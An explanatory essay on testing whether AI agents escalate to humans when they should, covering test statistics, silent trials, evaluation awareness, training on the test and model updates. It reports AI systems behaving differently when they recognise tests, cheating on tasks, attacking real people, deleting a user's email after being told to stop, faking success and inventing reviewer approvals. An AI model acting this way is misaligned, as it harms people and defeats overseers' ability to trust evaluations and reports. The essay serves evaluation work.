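A test that allows no misses can fail good systems. A system that misses only 1 case in 1,000 would fail a 300-case test 26% of the time. If testers instead allow up to two misses in 630 cases, a pass gives the same assurance about the 1% limit, and that system would fail only about 3% of the time.

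Testers can avoid the search by writing 300 hard cases themselves, but the result then applies only to the kinds of difficulty they thought of. The cases also have to differ from each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most test questions but treats each question as one independent unit, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. By that standard, 50 situations in six wordings each may provide little more evidence than 50 single cases, and finding no misses would only put the miss rate below about 6%. Running one case 1,000 times shows how consistent the system is on that case, but not how it would handle a different one.

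### Letting the system decide while humans act

After the constructed tests, a hospital can run the system silently. The system receives real cases and records what it would do, while staff decide and act as usual, so its mistakes harm nobody. Each kind of case also appears as often as it does in practice. Reviewers then examine the cases where the system and the staff disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, since both may have missed the same problem.

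OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method. The company took recent conversations with an older model, removed its response, and had an unreleased model write a new one. Across several releases, it used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur in real use, then checked the predictions after release. It registered its predictions in advance for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

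The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around a factor of ten. If escalation were as predictable, an estimated miss rate of 1% would mean a true rate between 0.7% and 1.5% about half the time. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. None of the examples OpenAI gives of the 20 behaviours is a failure to ask for help.

A replayed conversation also ends after one response. It can show that a system would have asked a patient about bleeding, but not what the patient would have answered or what the system would have done next. A silent trial has the same problem if the AI is designed to conduct the interview itself, as Doctronic's is, because staff ask the questions during the trial and so determine what information the AI receives. Agents that use tools are even harder to replay. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools,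 and gave it the original files and records of past tool calls. A model that tried to tell the imitation from real tool use then did no better than chance.

### When the system recognises the test

AI systems can often work out from the text in front of them that they are being tested, much as a medical resident knows when a supervisor is in the room. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

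Models have become better at telling tests from real use from one version to the next. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to identify which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. However, the models were asked directly and may not make this distinction unprompted.

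A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts. Testers may also have less written reasoning to rely on in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

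A model's recognising that it is being tested matters only if this changes what it does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated suspicion of a test had limited effect on their behaviour.

No published study appears to compare how often the same system escalates in tests and in real use. The closest is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026). It examines how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, which are often the moments when an agent should stop and ask. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate, in one direction when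 the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

On these results, a test could make a system look less safe than it is. An informal experiment published a week later suggests the opposite. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because "measuring agent behaviour" reveals part of the test's purpose. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so it is better evidence that the effect can be large than of how large it usually is.

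Developers' own reports are not enough to assess an AI system's readiness to seek help. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. A judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or by how much. To correct for an effect, a supervisor needs to know at least its direction.

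An AI system can also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Similarly, an agent that thinks its patients are fictional may see no reason to consult a doctor.

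In the worst case, a system's behaviour in a test it recognises is no evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose a system escalates every time it should in 300 test cases but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 12 cases then count as evidence, and no misses in 12 cases shows only that the miss rate is below about 22%. This assumption is too pessimistic for most systems, since suspecting a test doesn't always change what they do. But a developer who wants all 300 cases to count should have to show that suspecting a test doesn't change what the system does.

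Testers can check whether recognizing a test changes how often an AI system seeks help by running the same cases with and without a line announcing the test, and with correct and incorrect statements of its purpose. If the escalation rate stays the same, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance, then recognition matters less. Testers still need to specify what kind of recognition they measured, because benchmark-based safety claims can mislead without that information, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models.

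Another way is to use cases that the system can't distinguish from real ones. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as test-like 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests. This is a strong reason to prefer silent running and replayed cases to constructed ones wherever real cases exist. Constructed cases are still needed for dangers too rare to appear in ordinary traffic.

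### Training on the test

Developers can also make a test meaningless without intending to. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system on the same 300 cases that call for escalation, and each version has a 1% chance of missing any given case. If the versions' results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version misses none. The developer may in good faith report a perfect score for that version, although it is no better than the other 19. Independent testers can prevent this by keeping a set of cases secret, using it once, and writing new ones for the next attempt.

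Training a system on cases similar to those in the test can also make the test results misleading. Kaplan describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training received further safety training with chat-style prompts. It then appeared to behave well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Likewise, a prescription system trained on written vignettes about missing test results might pass a vignette test but fail to notice missing information during a real interview.

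### When the cases change

A valid test result can become out of date even if the system stays the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, a procedure it had followed for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Longer testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem.

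The overall miss rate can also rise because hard cases become more common. Suppose a system misses 1% of needed escalations among its usual patients and 20% among patients with several long-term illnesses. If the second group makes up 5% of the cases that need a human, the overall rate is about 2%. If a new insurance contract raises that share to 25%, the overall rate rises to almost 6%. A hospital can predict this increase if it has results for each group, so test reports should break down misses by patient type and task length.

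Once a system is in use, its owners can look for failures that the test didn't cover. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Owners therefore have to count escalations from the reviewers' records, because the agents' own reports would include those invented approvals.

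### What happens to earned trust after an update

Kaplan points out that companies update models without changing their names. He cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same access point, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A hospital's year of good results might therefore come from an earlier version of the system it now uses.

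To find out how sensitive a test is to such changes, Kaplan altered two small open models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He measured, among other things, whether the models accepted being stopped or modified, though not whether they asked for help. His method starts with a null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself. Suppose a prescription system is run twice on the same 300 cases and makes a different choice in six. If a new version differs from the old one in seven cases, that is no evidence of a change. If it differs in 30, something has changed, and reviewers should check whether those 30 include more missed escalations.

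The method can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. That is enough for many purposes, but even a fourfold increase in missed escalations, from 1% to 4%, is a shift of only three points. A developer who reports "no change" should therefore state how large a change the test could have failed to detect.

Kaplan's most worrying result came from the model that could reason before answering. Even when three-quarters of the advice in its training was harmful, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice. But when he switched the reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a system that escalated properly in the test might stop doing so after a change meant only to cut costs. Testers should run their cases at every reasoning setting the system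 will use.

Repeating the whole assessment after every small update would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of cases after each update, and to return to human review of every decision if the results differ by more than the variation found in the null test. The cases have to stay secret, or developers will end up training on them.

### How the evidence compares with evidence about a trainee

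| | Trainee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases observed | Usually few | Hundreds or thousands |
| Repeating a case | The trainee remembers it | Possible in many wordings |
| Unnoticed doubts | Leave no record | May appear in logs or internal activity |
| Personal stake | A career and a reputation | None |
| History | Years, in several settings | Often months, for one version |
| Change over time | Mostly gradual | Can be sudden |
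| Effect of one blind spot | That trainee's patients | Every patient the system serves |

The last row affects how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose two residents each overlook 5% of the cases that need a senior doctor. If their errors are unrelated, both will overlook only 0.25% of these cases. Real residents share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher. If an AI system also overlooks 5%, two copies of it will mostly overlook the same cases, so both might miss nearly 5%. A hospital therefore gains little by having one copy check another. But if a developer corrects a blind spot, the correction reaches every copy at once, while a hospital has to teach each resident separately.

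Trainees have a career to protect, which gives them a reason to hide their limits but also to be careful when nobody is watching. An AI system has no career, so it has neither reason, and threatening to withdraw its autonomy won't make it more careful. The threat can still influence its developer, who decides how to train it and which cases to escalate, so regulators who want a deterrent have to aim it at the developer.

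A trainee's history is also broader than most test records. By the time a resident works alone at night, teachers and colleagues have seen them tired, bored, criticised and wrong, often on several wards. These observations are less precise than a 300-case test, but they cover circumstances that nobody would have thought to include in one. An AI system may have a record of a million decisions that covers far fewer circumstances, because they all concern prescription renewals.

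### Where the idea of character helps and misleads

Supervisors often summarise such a history as a judgement of character, such as that a resident is careful or bluffs. Similar judgements can be useful for AI systems. Kaplan calls a model's stable behavioural tendencies its disposition, and some of these tendencies change together. In one study he cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. A supervisor who catches a system inventing a test result therefore has some reason to check its other reports, as with a resident. Thinking about character also encourages testers to try unfamiliar situations instead of checking only the written rules.

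The comparison with residents is misleading if we take it to mean that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. Residents are inconsistent too, and in the Canadian examination data, good self-monitoring of one kind barely predicted another. But nobody expects a resident to stop calling for help because someone rephrased the ward's instructions, whereas a line in the prompt, a reasoning setting or an update can have that kind of effect on an AI system. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating even evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena, not as a single psychological property that a model has or lacks.

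Supervisors can learn less by asking an AI system what it would do than by asking a trainee. A resident who says "I'd ring you" may be bluffing, but most people feel some pressure to act as they said they would. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The "what would you have done if...?" conversation that ten Cate and Hoff proposed for trainees is therefore a poor substitute for putting an AI system in the situation.

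Apologies raise the same problem. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". A supervisor could take such an admission from a resident as a sign that the mistake was less likely to happen again. An agent's admission does not change how it handles the next inbox unless someone retrains the model, changes its software, or stores the lesson where the agent will use it.
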